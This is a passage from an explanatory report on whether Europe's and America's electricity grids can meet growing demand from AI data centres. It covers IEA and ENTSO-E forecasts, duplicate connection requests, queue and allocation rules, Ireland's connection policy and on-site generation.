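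Mehdi Paryavi wants Europe to slow down for military reasons. Kitson (2026), in *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets*, identifies him as a UN adviser and the founder of a think tank, the International Data Center Authority. In an interview for Euronews' *Data centres are the new front line* (2026), he called for Europe to slow its "AI factories", the EU's name for the AI computing centres it supports. According to the summary in the Russian version of the interview, Euronews' *Дата-центры становятся новой линией фронта* (2026), drone strikes on Ukraine should make Europe reconsider where it puts AI infrastructure. This argument concerns siting and defence, and it would apply even if the grid had ample spare capacity.

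The interview is easy to confuse with UNECE's warning because both came from people connected with the UN within six weeks of each other. Euronews added to the confusion by stating in the French version's web address that the UN itself wants to slow Europe's AI factories. In its release, UNECE asked for planning and conditions and did not call for a slowdown or a moratorium.

Other public officials have taken positions similar to UNECE's. The mayors of 36 cities planned to launch a pact on urban data centres in June 2026, according to The National's *UN chief launches AI green charter to curb data centres* (2026). They want data centres to use resources efficiently, involve local residents and help to lower costs, but do not reject them. The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, told AI companies that they were welcome if they supported clean power and recycled their waste heat, according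 to The Next Web's *EU tells Big Tech to align AI data centres with climate goals*.

It is unclear how firmly the EU will insist on this. A leaked draft suggests it wants more data centres but will not impose new green commitments, according to Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026). Even the existing rules have had limited success, since only 36% of data centres had reported their energy use, according to The Next Web.

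### Where the views part

UNECE, the supporters of flexibility, the doubters and the campaigners agree on more than their headlines suggest. Hardly anyone disputes that some local grids are full. They differ over these questions:

- How much of the planned demand will arrive, and where? If many projects never open, grid operators could waste money by building for all of them, and a general moratorium would be harder to justify.
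- Can governments speed up the expansion of the grid? The case for rationing connections, and for pausing them, is much weaker if a new line takes four years instead of ten.
- How dangerous are AI data centres to the stability of the system? UN News reported that trouble had begun, UNECE wrote only that it could happen, and ENTSO-E thinks the same equipment can help to prevent it.
- Will companies reduce their demand when the grid needs them to? The case for data centres as grid support depends on this. Its supporters still have to settle whether good prices are enough or whether regulators must make flexibility a condition of connection.
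- Who pays, and who gains? The IEA finds that higher demand need not raise electricity prices if governments adopt the right policies and investments. The campaigners expect Europeans to bear the burden of sites that mostly serve American companies, and UNECE has a similar worry about countries that supply the power while others capture the value.
- What are the environmental costs, and would conditions on new sites reduce them enough? Jørgensen and the mayors think data centres can be acceptable on the right terms. The campaigners want to see how expansion fits with Europe's climate commitments before it goes any further.
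- Who has to prove their case? Supporters of conditional connections would let a company build once it meets the terms. Supporters of a moratorium would first make public authorities show that the new capacity is needed.

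## How fast data-centre electricity demand will grow

The 485 and 950 TWh that UNECE cited are global estimates from the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*. The IEA bases them largely on counts of equipment. Utilities often instead add up the projects that developers say they want to build. This method can produce much larger errors, and most complaints about inflated forecasts concern forecasts made this way.

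### From chips to terawatt-hours

The calculation starts with the number of chips that manufacturers ship. Multiplying the number in use by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power, gives the computers' maximum power draw. Chips are sometimes idle or waiting for data, so the next step is to multiply by utilisation, the average share of that maximum that the equipment uses. Finally, multiplying by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a whole site's power to that of its computers, accounts for cooling and other overheads.

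A data centre with 100,000 AI chips that each need 1.5 kilowatts at full load would need 150 MW to run them all at full load. At 70% utilisation, the chips would average 105 MW. With a PUE of 1.3, the whole site would average about 137 MW, or 1.2 TWh a year. At 60% utilisation, it would use about 1.0 TWh a year. A ten-point error in utilisation therefore changes the estimate by a seventh, which is roughly the annual growth rate that the IEA projects.

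These corrections can be large in Europe. ENTSO-E says that cooling can take 30% or more of a site's electricity and that the average European PUE is around 1.5. The 12.7 GW of computers in Europe's data centres would therefore need about 19 GW with overheads, or 167 TWh a year if they ran at full power all year. ENTSO-E estimates that European data centres used 87 TWh in 2024, about half of that.

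Forecasters can use chip shipments to estimate demand over the next year or two. Beyond that, they also need to judge how many of the data centres that companies have announced or started will open. The IEA expects some of these projects to fail. It uses satellite images to check which are progressing, and found that the capacity of "AI factories", its term for the most advanced AI data centres, had more than tripled in 18 months.

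The report's reviewers included staff from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the chip designer NVIDIA and the American grid operator PJM. These companies know a lot about their own equipment, but the IEA wants them to disclose energy use more systematically. Until they do, utilisation will remain one of the less reliable figures in any forecast.

### How the 2030 figure has moved

In its first report on the subject, from April 2025, the IEA expected data centres to use about 945 TWh in 2030, close to Japan's entire electricity consumption (James, 2026, *The electricity the world's data centres swallow may roughly double by 2030*). Its new report, published in April 2026 according to the trade site w.media (*Data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026), raised the 2030 figure by only 5 TWh.

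The figure of roughly 1,000 TWh in the *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 is about 5% higher than the April figure, though it is approximate, so the true revision could be smaller or larger. Euronews specified that the November figure belongs to the Stated Policies Scenario. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, explained for the climate publication Carbon Brief that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but does not assume that governments will keep all their pledges. The IEA called the April figure its central projection, so some of the increase may come from different assumptions about policy rather than new information about data centres.

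| IEA forecast | Starting point | 2030 | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 415 TWh (2024) | 945 TWh | 14.7% |
| April 2026 | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh | 14.4% |
| November 2026 | 485 TWh (2025) | about 1,000 TWh | 15.6% |

The last row uses the April estimate for 2025 to make the rates comparable.

The IEA describes the 17% rise in 2025 as in line with its projections. One year is a weak test of a forecast for 2030, but it does count against the idea that the IEA was badly overestimating demand. If growth stayed at 17%, data centres would use about 1,060 TWh in 2030, so even the November figure implies that growth will slow a little.

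The range of projections widens after 2030. In the IEA's 2025 report, data centres could use up to 45% more electricity than in the base case, reaching around 4.4% of world demand by 2035, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. If world demand keeps growing by 3% a year, that would be nearly 1,700 TWh. The report's lowest case, which assumes slower AI adoption by companies, had about 700 TWh in 2035. That is less than the IEA now expects for 2030, so data centres' consumption would have to fall in the early 2030s or stop growing well before 2030.

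### How much of the growth is AI

UNECE's two totals differ by 465 TWh, but some accounts put the extra demand by 2030 at 350 TWh. The 350 TWh figure probably covers AI alone, since it is almost exactly three-quarters of 465.

The IEA's growth rates fit this explanation. It expects consumption at AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. If tripling adds 350 TWh, these sites used about 175 TWh in 2025 and will use about 525 TWh in 2030. Their consumption grew by 50% in 2025, so they would have used about 117 TWh in 2024. Subtracting these figures from the totals leaves 298 TWh for all other data centres in 2024 and 310 TWh in 2025, a rise of 4%, which is plausible for ordinary computing. The match does not prove that the 350 TWh was calculated this way. The IEA also expects data-centre emissions of 350 million tonnes in 2035, and someone may have attached the wrong unit to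 that figure.

The tripling over five years implies growth of about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025, whatever the starting figure. If AI-focused sites did start at 175 TWh and grew by 35% a year instead, they would use 785 TWh in 2030, bringing the total for all data centres to about 1,200 TWh. The IEA expects growth to slow mainly because chips, equipment and grid connections are in short supply.

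### Europe and the United States

Growth in Europe is slower. ENTSO-E expects data centres there to use at least 134 TWh in 2030, up from 87 TWh in 2024, or about 7.5% more each year. To reach its range of 199 to 254 TWh in 2035, growth would have to rise to between 8% and 14% a year after 2030. ENTSO-E gives no upper estimate for 2030, and demand that year could be well above 134 TWh.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the IEA's world total. The 87 TWh figure would be 21% of the 415 TWh that the IEA estimated for 2024, although the IEA put Europe's share of the world's data centres at 15%. ENTSO-E took its figures from an Accenture analysis that drew on several sources, and its Europe extends well beyond the EU. The two organisations evidently count differently, so subtracting one's figures from the other's would be meaningless.

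ENTSO-E expects colocation sites, whose owners lease space and power to other companies, to account for more than 70% of the increase in Europe's computing load over the next five years. Colocation sites of more than 50 MW are growing by about 30% a year, compared with 8% for smaller ones. Data centres that banks, government agencies and other organisations run for themselves are hardly growing. The shift to colocation makes demand harder to forecast, because a colocation company may apply for power before it knows which tenants will use it or how much they will use.

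EU policy could push demand above these estimates. The European Commission intends to triple the EU's data-centre capacity, which would take it from 9.9 GW of computing equipment to almost 30 GW. At today's average utilisation and PUE, the data centres would use about 200 TWh a year. That equals the low estimate for the whole of Europe in 2035, and the Commission wants the capacity in place several years earlier. ENTSO-E expects computing capacity across Europe to grow by only about 70% between 2025 and 2030.

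The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that total electricity demand will grow by an average of 2.3% a year in the EU up to 2030 and by close to 2% in the United States. The American rate is more than twice that of the past decade, and data centres are one of the main reasons. EU consumption is recovering from a fall and will not return to its 2021 level before 2028. Europe's power stations have therefore supplied more electricity in the past than they do now, but this does not relieve substations that are already full.

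American utilities expect far more growth than the IEA does. *Large Loads 201*, a paper by Peluso, Sherwood and colleagues for a conference on energy efficiency, cites a compilation of US forecasts by the consultancy Grid Strategies that put 2030 "peak load" at 166 GW, six times the previous figure. This must be the expected increase in peak load, because average US demand is already well over 400 GW.

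American users consume a little over 4,000 TWh a year. Growth of 2% a year for five years would add about 430 TWh, or an average of about 50 GW across all uses, not just data centres. Peaks can grow by more than averages, especially if hot afternoons drive them, but that would not easily explain the threefold gap between 50 GW and 166 GW. Either the IEA has missed a large part of the coming growth or the utilities have counted demand that will not occur.

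### Why planned projects are a poor forecast

In Britain, an extreme case, developers have proposed 140 data centres that could together require 50 GW, or 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. If all of them opened by 2030 and ran near full capacity, they would account for nearly all of the 53 GW growth in average demand that the IEA's April forecast implies worldwide.

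The IEA's November report makes a similar comparison. *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, summarised it as fewer than 100 projects equalling Britain's peak electricity demand. The article also relayed the IEA's warning that the surge in data-centre investment is pushing grids close to their limits. Proposed projects can burden the engineers who have to study each application, even if many of them never open.

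Duplicate applications account for some of the excess. Suppose a company wants one 300 MW campus, applies to three utilities (A, B and C) in the same region and plans to build wherever it gets power first. Each utility also expects 100 MW of ordinary growth from homes and businesses. None of them knows about the other applications, so each includes the campus in its forecast. The company eventually builds in utility B's area.

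| Utility | Ordinary growth | Campus in forecast | Total forecast | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 MW | 300 MW | 400 MW | 100 MW |
| B | 100 MW | 300 MW | 400 MW | 400 MW |
| C | 100 MW | 300 MW | 400 MW | 100 MW |
| Region | 300 MW | 900 MW | 1,200 MW | 600 MW |

Each utility's forecast for its own area is defensible, but the regional total is twice what it should be. If all three utilities prepared for 400 MW, two of them would build for customers who never came, and other users might have to pay part of the cost.

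The utilities could instead assume that each application has a one-in-three chance of success. Each would then add 100 MW for the campus, and the regional forecast would be correct at 600 MW. But the local forecasts for A and C would each be 100 MW too high, and B's would be 200 MW too low. Weighting projects by their chances helps a region decide how many power stations it needs, but it is much less useful for deciding where to put a transmission line.

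Developers may also apply for more capacity than they need because they are competing for a limited supply, as Peluso and colleagues note. The largest projects plan to increase their demand over as long as ten years, and the IEA finds that data centres often start with a larger grid connection than they need and add servers gradually. If the campus in the example opened in 2030 with half its servers, the region's demand would grow by 450 MW that year, against a forecast of 1,200 MW.

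Grid Strategies estimates that American forecasts overstate data-centre load by about 25 GW. Running at two-thirds of capacity, 25 GW of data centres would use about 146 TWh a year, more than ENTSO-E's minimum estimate for data centres in the whole of Europe in 2030. But 25 GW is 15% of the forecast 166 GW increase, and removing it would leave 141 GW. The estimate is therefore a good reason to distrust the size of the American forecasts, but not to doubt that demand is growing.

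Utilities can reduce such errors by checking how far each project has got. Utilities in Northern Virginia, which have long experience with data centres, assign each project a probability based on the milestones it has passed. A signed connection agreement counts for much more than an enquiry. Other utilities have little history to go on and add generic blocks of demand based on the interest they receive. Peluso and colleagues recommend asking early whether the developer controls the site, has the right zoning and has secured a water connection. A company that has applied in three places is unlikely to have done all of this in each. The researchers also advise utilities to choose investments that would work reasonably well under several forecasts rather than the best one for a single forecast.

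Construction is harder to overstate than plans. In the United States, many developers plan to generate power on site from natural gas, but the IEA's satellite tracking indicates that work has begun on only about one-fifth of these projects. The rest may be at an earlier stage, but a forecast that counted them all as certain could overstate the growth in demand.

These objections apply much less to the 950 TWh that UNECE used. A developer can apply for power in three places but can install a given chip in only one, so duplicate applications do not inflate a count of chips. UNECE's global figures can therefore be about right even where the local forecasts that grid operators use to decide what to build are far too high. The global forecast could still be wrong about how many chips companies will buy or how heavily they will use them.

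### Efficiency against heavier use

The other argument for lower forecasts is that AI is becoming much more efficient. The IEA finds that better software and chips have recently cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold a year. A simple text query now typically uses less electricity than a television running for the same time. If such queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume.

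People are also using AI for tasks that need much more energy. Generating a video, or having an AI agent carry out a multi-step task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as producing a short piece of text. If 100 simple requests use 100 units of energy, a tenfold improvement in efficiency cuts that to 10. But if one of those requests becomes an agent task that takes 1,000 times as much energy as a simple request, the total rises to about 110 units, more than before the improvement. Major AI providers reported that their active users tripled over the past year, and a matching rise in requests would bring the total to about 330.

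Figures for 2025 suggest that AI use is growing faster than efficiency is improving. Electricity consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by half that year, even though the energy needed for each task fell steeply. If each task took a tenth of the energy it had a year earlier, these sites would have handled about 15 times as many tasks. This is only a rough estimate, because they also use electricity to train new models.

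Efficiency may also not reduce demand much in the next few years because AI companies are short of chips. When better software lets a chip do twice the work, its owner can use it to serve more customers and has little reason to switch it off, so the chip draws about as much power as before. The power density of AI servers also increased elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to increase another fourfold by 2027, when a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households.

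Efficiency is a better argument against longer-term forecasts. If a campus is due to reach full power in ten years, its last halls will hold chips that nobody has designed yet. If demand for computing has levelled off by then, those chips may do all the work customers want with much less electricity than the company reserved. Peluso and colleagues cite this possibility as one reason for utilities to require companies to reach their planned demand within five years.

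### What shortages change

Shortages of chips and equipment hold down actual electricity consumption, but they can also make planned demand look larger. A developer who fears a long wait for power has more reason to apply early, to several utilities, and for more than it needs. The gap between the power companies request and the power they use is therefore likely to be widest during shortages.

The most important computing shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. The IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. While it lasts, memory production limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. This makes the highest forecasts for the next few years less likely, and the 17% growth in 2025 may understate how much computing customers wanted.

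Shortages of electrical equipment affect where demand appears more than they affect the world total, because a company that has chips but no power can often install them in another region or country. A shortage of memory, by contrast, reduces demand everywhere. Peluso and colleagues cite evidence that a lack of transformers and other transmission equipment is delaying projects by four to five years. Gas turbines are also scarce, after orders rose by 70% in 2025.

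Capital could also become scarce. According to the IEA, investment in data centres has outgrown what companies can fund themselves, so the pace of construction now depends on lenders and shareholders. If investors lost confidence in AI's profits, they could slow growth sooner than any improvement in chips would. Existing sites would probably keep running, and the cuts would fall mainly on projects not yet started.

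The IEA thinks that investment to ease shortages of chips and transformers, together with energy-intensive uses of AI, could push data-centre consumption above its projections after 2030. A transmission line that a grid operator starts planning now may open in the mid-2030s, and the IEA's 2025 cases for consumption at that time range from 700 to nearly 1,700 TWh. ENTSO-E's high estimate for Europe in 2035 is only 28% above its low one. That range looks too narrow, because European data centres depend on the same chips and investors as those elsewhere.

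## Whether grids can be expanded and shared out in time

Even if a grid operator knew exactly how much power data centres would need in 2035, it would still have to start building almost at once. UNECE says a data centre takes two to five years and a transmission line more than ten. That is true in Europe's crowded hubs and for sites that need a new line, but the difference is smaller in much of the rest of Europe.

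### Where the years go

The IEA finds that a data centre typically takes one to two years to build, which makes the gap look wider. UNECE's longer range probably covers design, permits and equipment installation as well as construction.

A transmission line takes longer largely because it crosses many people's land. Planners first model how power will flow, check whether existing lines could carry it, and compare routes. They then assess environmental effects, consult the public and apply for permits, and any municipality or landowner along the route may object. Once the route is approved, the operator secures the remaining land, completes the design and orders transformers, cables and towers before crews build and test the line.

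The length of each stage varies widely between countries. The durations in the schedule below are assumptions, chosen to total eleven years, consistent with UNECE's "more than a decade". The schedule begins in 2026, when a company orders a 300 MW campus in a district whose existing lines have 100 MW of spare capacity.

| Period | Transmission line | Campus |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2028 | Grid studies and choice of route (2 years) | Design, permits and early construction |
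| 2028–2032 | Environmental assessment, permits and appeals (4 years) | Opens in 2029 with 100 MW |
| 2032–2034 | Land, final design and equipment orders (2 years) | Still has only 100 MW |
| 2034–2037 | Construction and testing (3 years) | Still has only 100 MW |
| 2037 | Enters service | Receives the full 300 MW |

The campus would run for eight years on a third of the power its owner wanted. If the owner replaced chips every four to six years, as PwC expects, none of the chips from 2029 would still be in use when the line opened.

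Governments and grid operators could shorten this schedule considerably. Halving the permit stage would save two years. If the operator had studied the region before the company applied, that would save another two. Ordering equipment during the permit stage might save one more, at the risk of buying transformers for a line that never gets permission. With all three changes, the line would open in 2032, but the campus would still have waited three years.

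Many sites do not need a new power line. Sometimes the obstacle is a substation transformer, and replacing it avoids most of the land and permit work that a new line would require. ENTSO-E claims, more modestly than UNECE, that reinforcing the grid usually takes several years, often longer than developing a data centre.

Planning disputes can delay data centres too. Ireland's planning authority approved one near Ennis, in County Clare, in 2024, and opponents were still trying to overturn the decision two years later, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre in Ennis* (2026). UNECE's figure of two to five years fits a project that isn't challenged in court.

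### How long developers wait

Developers in the European Union wait two to ten years for a grid connection, depending on the country, according to the IEA. The average is seven to ten years in the five main hubs of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. Agora Energiewende gives the same range for the longest queues. Energy Central's *Grids for data centers*, a summary of research by the energy think tank Ember, mentions a queue of up to 13 years.

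The average wait for a grid connection in Europe is about four years. For a company that takes four years to design, approve and build a data centre, this wait would add little delay if it applied at the start. Delays are serious in data centre hubs, where the wait can be twice as long as the whole project.

Queue times are also an imperfect measure of how long it takes to build a line. A developer may wait behind projects that will never open, and the wait would shorten without any construction if those projects withdrew. According to ENTSO-E, developers apply in several places and often keep their position in the queue long after they could realistically build.

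Some queues have grown far beyond any plausible demand. *Put Up or Shut Down*, by the newsletter writer samuelsurium, reports a Texas queue of 438 GW in 2026, up from 63 GW in 2024, and Danish requests totalling nine times the country's peak demand. A personal newsletter is a weak source for such numbers, but the piece reasonably points out that if nine-tenths of the Texas requests were spurious, the rest would still come to about 44 GW, roughly half the state's peak demand.

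In an industry survey that ENTSO-E cites, 76% of European data-centre operators named access to power among their biggest challenges for the next three years. That is unsurprising, since they have an interest in faster connections, but no other concern reached 40%.

### Ireland's restrictions and their replacement

Ireland is UNECE's best example, because data centres have already changed its electricity system. Their share of Irish electricity consumption rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023, and they accounted for 85% of the growth in demand, according to the *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* by the country's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU). In Dublin, data centres used almost 80% of electricity in 2023, according to Ember's *Grids for data centres*.

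In November 2021 the CRU directed grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The regulator said it did not want a moratorium, but its criteria were strict enough to have the effect of one, as the law firm William Fry explains in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*. Ember expected the standstill in Dublin to last until 2028.

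The CRU had already replaced the direction on 12 December 2025 with new criteria, which DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) sets out. For a data centre with a connection above 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW), grid operators now consider its location and whether it can provide new dispatchable generation on site or nearby. Dispatchable generation is a supply that someone can turn on when needed, such as a gas engine or a battery. ENTSO-E describes the rule as requiring on-site generation equal to 100% of capacity.

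The policy also has a renewable requirement for data centres of 1 megavolt-ampere or more, according to Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026). They must match at least 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland. They do not have to reach that share immediately. The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) says they must do so "eventually".

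Only the first requirement guarantees new supply on the data centre's side of a bottleneck. A data centre that draws an average of 130 MW uses 1.14 TWh a year. To match 80% of that with wind power, its owner would need about 350 MW of turbines running at an average of 30% of their capacity. Those turbines would need their own grid connection, so the rule can lengthen one queue while shortening another.

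In addition to setting connection rules, the CRU required grid operators to regularly publish information on available capacity and future constraints, and to set out a connection process by 31 March 2026. It also called for a State-led plan for where the industry should grow, which the CRU cannot draw up alone.

The new policy allows considerable growth. A parliamentary committee heard in September 2026 that data centres might account for about 35% of Irish electricity demand by 2035, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI ‘require power in excess of that* (2026). Three environmental groups have challenged the policy in the High Court because it lets data centres rely on fossil fuels, and The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026) reported the opening of the case on 17 November. Lawyers for the regulator replied that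 it had not breached climate law and that its primary role was to protect security of supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026). If the groups win, developers may again be unsure of the terms on which they can connect.

### Dutch limits and American equipment

UNECE wrote that the Netherlands had tightened planning decisions because of both infrastructure and land. In February 2022 the Dutch government barred municipalities for nine months from approving data centres that would cover more than ten hectares and need at least 70 MW, except in two northern areas. A size limit protects farmland and open landscape but does little to relieve an overloaded substation, because five sites of 60 MW need as much power as one of 300 MW.

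The grid has been the tighter limit. According to Ember, data centres use 7% of the Netherlands' electricity but at least a third of Amsterdam's. Ember describes the measures taken by grid operators there, in Ireland and in Frankfurt as an effective ban on new data centres until at least 2030. Ireland's new policy has made part of that description out of date.

These restrictions have pushed some demand across borders. Ember connects the surge of very large applications in Flanders, the northern half of Belgium, to grid conditions in the Netherlands and Germany. Developers had also noticed that Belgian operators were planning for growth in data centres. The operators then raised concerns about the number of applications and began working with the Flemish government on where the new sites should go. By contrast, Ireland's transmission operator, EirGrid, warned its government of a possible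 "mass exodus" of data centres.

UNECE presented the American example as evidence of a mismatch that is "already visible", but it cited only a projected strain on equipment supply. The equipment delays that Peluso and colleagues describe are better evidence. An equipment shortage is harder for governments to fix than slow permitting, because legal deadlines can speed up officials but not transformer factories with full order books. Data centres also buy transformers for their own substations, so they compete for equipment with the utilities trying to connect them.

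### Why data centres cluster, and what moves them

Data centres first clustered around large cities because being close to users shortens response times. Once a city has many data centres, it also has the fibre links, contractors and customers that a new one needs.

Much of this matters less for AI training. A bank's payment system has to respond at once, but a training run that lasts for weeks can take place hundreds of kilometres from its users. Agora Energiewende argues that moving data is far cheaper than moving electricity. By its figures, 100 km of transmission line costs between €30 million and €200 million, and 100 km of optical fibre between €1.4 million and €4.2 million. A developer that had to pay for either the line or the fibre would usually build near the power. Developers often do not face that choice, because other grid users may pay part of the line's cost.

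Data centres have begun to spread beyond Europe's five main hubs, though slowly. Ember expects their electricity use to grow by 55% in the hubs between 2024 and 2030, and by 110% elsewhere. The hubs' share of European capacity would fall from 62% to 55%. On those figures, the hubs would still account for about 45% of the growth. Some of it will occur in Paris, where the grid still has room. Sites with existing agreements can also keep adding servers, even where new applicants cannot connect. The IEA finds that most of the capacity companies have announced is in existing hubs, although Spain and Finland are emerging as new ones.

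Denmark has the clearest record of steering data centres by building grid capacity first. Its transmission operator, Energinet, was preparing high-voltage substations for them as early as 2017, and Danish data centre capacity then grew by 26% a year for five years, according to Ember. Cheap, low-carbon electricity and a cool climate also helped. Growth is now slowing as the grid fills up in the most popular zones, so building early delayed the grid constraints that other countries face but did not prevent them.

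Published maps of spare capacity are a cheaper tool. Elia, the Belgian transmission operator, publishes one that shows how much new load each area could take in 2027 and 2031. Users can compare the capacity available to a site that needs full power at all times with that available to a site that accepts 20% flexibility. Developers can use the map to rule out unsuitable locations before spending money on them. But the maps do not guarantee a connection, and ENTSO-E warns that without good queue rules, speculative requests may concentrate wherever a map shows spare capacity.

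A data centre project can have a site with enough power and still fail for other reasons. An American firm chose County Mayo, in the west of Ireland, because of the electricity constraints around Dublin, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026). Moving away from a constrained area is roughly what a grid planner would want, but the firm lost its planning permission over climate concerns.

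### Who gets the capacity that exists

Since new lines arrive slowly, the rules for sharing existing capacity matter a great deal over the next decade. Their effects are easiest to see in a small example. Suppose that a substation has 100 MW to spare and four applicants want it:

- A speculator applied first, for a 100 MW data centre, but has no land.
- An AI company applied later, also for 100 MW, and has land, permits and finance.
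- A factory needs 80 MW to replace its gas furnaces with electric ones, and is still waiting for a permit.
- A hospital needs 20 MW for a new wing that it has not finished designing.

| Rule | Who gets the capacity | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | The speculator | The other three, while the capacity stands idle |
| Project maturity | The AI company | The factory and the hospital, which are not ready |
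| Auction | Probably the AI company | The factory and the hospital, which cannot match its bid |
| Public priority | The factory and the hospital | The AI company |
| Conditional connection | The factory and the hospital at all times, the AI company when they leave room | The AI company, during interruptions |

A first come, first served rule for grid connections is simple, prevents officials from playing favourites and lets applicants know their place in the queue, but it rewards whoever files paperwork earliest.

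Queues based on maturity instead give priority to projects that are further along. Applicants may have to show land rights, a permit or financing, and ENTSO-E also lists deposits and penalties for late withdrawal as possible tools. It cites recent reforms in Romania, the United Kingdom and the United States that move in this direction. This method removes the speculator from the example, but a project's place in the queue still doesn't depend on what the electricity is for. The method also favours companies that can afford to buy land and pay deposits before they know whether they will get power, and ENTSO-E cautions that guarantees must not unjustly favour projects with larger budgets.

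An auction would give capacity to whoever would pay the most for it, and the revenue could help fund grid reinforcement. AI companies would win many auctions because their chips are so expensive that an extra year of operation can justify a very high bid. A hospital could not match that bid, even if its new wing mattered more to the district. Auctions therefore work best where the authorities first set aside capacity for essential users.

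Under public priority, officials make that judgement openly. Finland has moved partway towards this by ending automatic priority for large data centres that do not generate power locally. The approach protects users with little money, but officials must compare things that have no common measure, and each refusal can lead to lobbying or a lawsuit. Speculators may also relabel their projects to fit the government's stated priorities.

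Conditional connections let operators use the same equipment more fully. In the example, the factory may run at half power on weekends and at night, which leaves 40 MW or more for the AI company. ENTSO-E describes a typical arrangement as a smaller guaranteed amount plus conditional capacity that the operator can withdraw when the system is constrained. Such connections disadvantage data centres that cannot tolerate interruptions, and the system depends on the AI company cutting its demand when asked.

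All five rules work better if operators can recover unused capacity. ENTSO-E gives the example of a site with a contract for 50 MW that runs at 20 to 30 MW for an extended period. This is common when the owner leases space to many small customers, because filling the building can take two or three years. Some connection agreements therefore raise the contracted amount in steps. Taking back the unused 20 MW after a fixed time would help the next applicant much sooner than a new line could. However, too short a deadline would also take capacity from honest developers who are still finding tenants.

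### Generating power on site

A company that does not want to wait for a grid connection can generate its own power. The World Economic Forum's *AI data centres are generating their own power* (2026) describes arrangements ranging from temporary supply until a site is connected, through partial self-supply, to full independence.

ENTSO-E cites an analysis of one American data centre, which found that combining on-site generation with flexible demand could bring full operation forward by three to five years. For the campus in the earlier schedule, that would mean full power between 2032 and 2034 instead of 2037. The result comes from a single site, however, and depends on the company obtaining generators. Gas turbines are also scarce, so many developers will have to wait for turbines instead of a grid connection.

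Full independence from the grid is also costly. A national grid has hundreds of power stations that can cover for one another, so each customer pays for only a small share of the reserve. An isolated campus has to own its reserve. If it needs 300 MW from engines of 50 MW each, six are enough when all of them are working, but its owner would want at least one or two more to cover repairs and breakdowns. This is one reason many companies treat on-site power as temporary or supplementary and still want a grid connection.

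In Ireland, the bottleneck can move from the electricity grid to the gas supply. Seventeen planned data centres would need as much gas as six large gas-fired power stations or 2.6 million homes, more homes than Ireland has, according to the regulator's analysis reported in The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026). The regulator warned that the expansion would make it hard to find enough gas in extreme cold, when households need the most heating.

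One proposed solution, similar to a conditional grid connection, was to offer cheaper gas to data centres that accepted possible interruptions. Three weeks later, a parliamentary committee heard that the regulator had ruled out reduced gas prices (Ní Aodha, 2026, *Reduced gas prices for data centres ruled out by energy regulator*). Whatever the price, if the gas network has to cut off data centres on the coldest days, their generators cannot support the electricity grid on those days unless the data centres store another fuel.

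On-site generation is therefore most useful where the only shortage is in local power line capacity. A data centre can relieve the grid if it is near a gas pipeline with ample spare capacity, or if it has space for solar panels and large batteries. If many data centres turn to the same gas network at once, that network replaces the grid as their shared constraint.

### Shortening the queue

The European Commission's *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector* (2026), sent to the Council on 3 June, calls for building grids faster and sharing them better. The Commission regards slow network development as a main cause of the queues. It points to provisions for quicker permits in its separate European Grids Package, and wants operators to involve large users early in order to invest ahead of demand.

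The Commission favours moving away from first come, first served in allocating grid capacity and giving more weight to a project's maturity. It wants national regulators to create a framework for flexible connection agreements. Developers can consult Capacitypedia, an EU-wide portal that gathers information on where grids have spare capacity.

The main new measure is a model agreement between data-centre operators, energy companies and public authorities, which the Commission planned to publish in the second half of 2026. It could cover information sharing, site selection, clean generation and a use-it-or-lose-it rule against speculative reservations, and local parties would then adapt it. The Commission said it would consider legislation if necessary, so for now much depends on whether national regulators and companies choose to take part.

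In its roadmap, the Commission expects installed data-centre capacity in the EU to rise from about 12 GW in 2025 to about 28 GW by 2030, an increase of 133%, which leaves little time to prepare the grids. Quicker permits will mostly help data centres that open in the 2030s, but better queue rules and flexible connections could help before 2030.

The IEA expects slower growth than the Commission. It found in 2025 that announced projects in Europe totalled about 130% of installed capacity, but it expected capacity to grow by only 70% between 2024 and 2030, partly because of grid congestion. The two bodies may count capacity differently. Even so, the Commission's figure seems to require nearly every announced project to open on time, which is unlikely with waits of seven to ten years in the hubs.

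The United States has focused on how large users connect to the grid. In October 2025 the energy secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to consider standard rules for loads above 20 MW that connect directly to the transmission network. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM, the largest American grid operator, to write clearer rules for data centres that share a site with a power station. Common rules can shorten the studies done before a connection and make duplicate applications easier to spot. But states still make most decisions about where lines can run, so a developer might learn sooner that its site needs a new line but still wait as long for it to be built.

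## Whether AI data centres can destabilise a power system

A data centre can disturb the power system even when the lines that feed it have spare capacity. This has happened several times in the United States. In the largest case, data centres in Virginia dropped about 3,800 MW of demand without warning in July 2026. None of the events described below caused a blackout.

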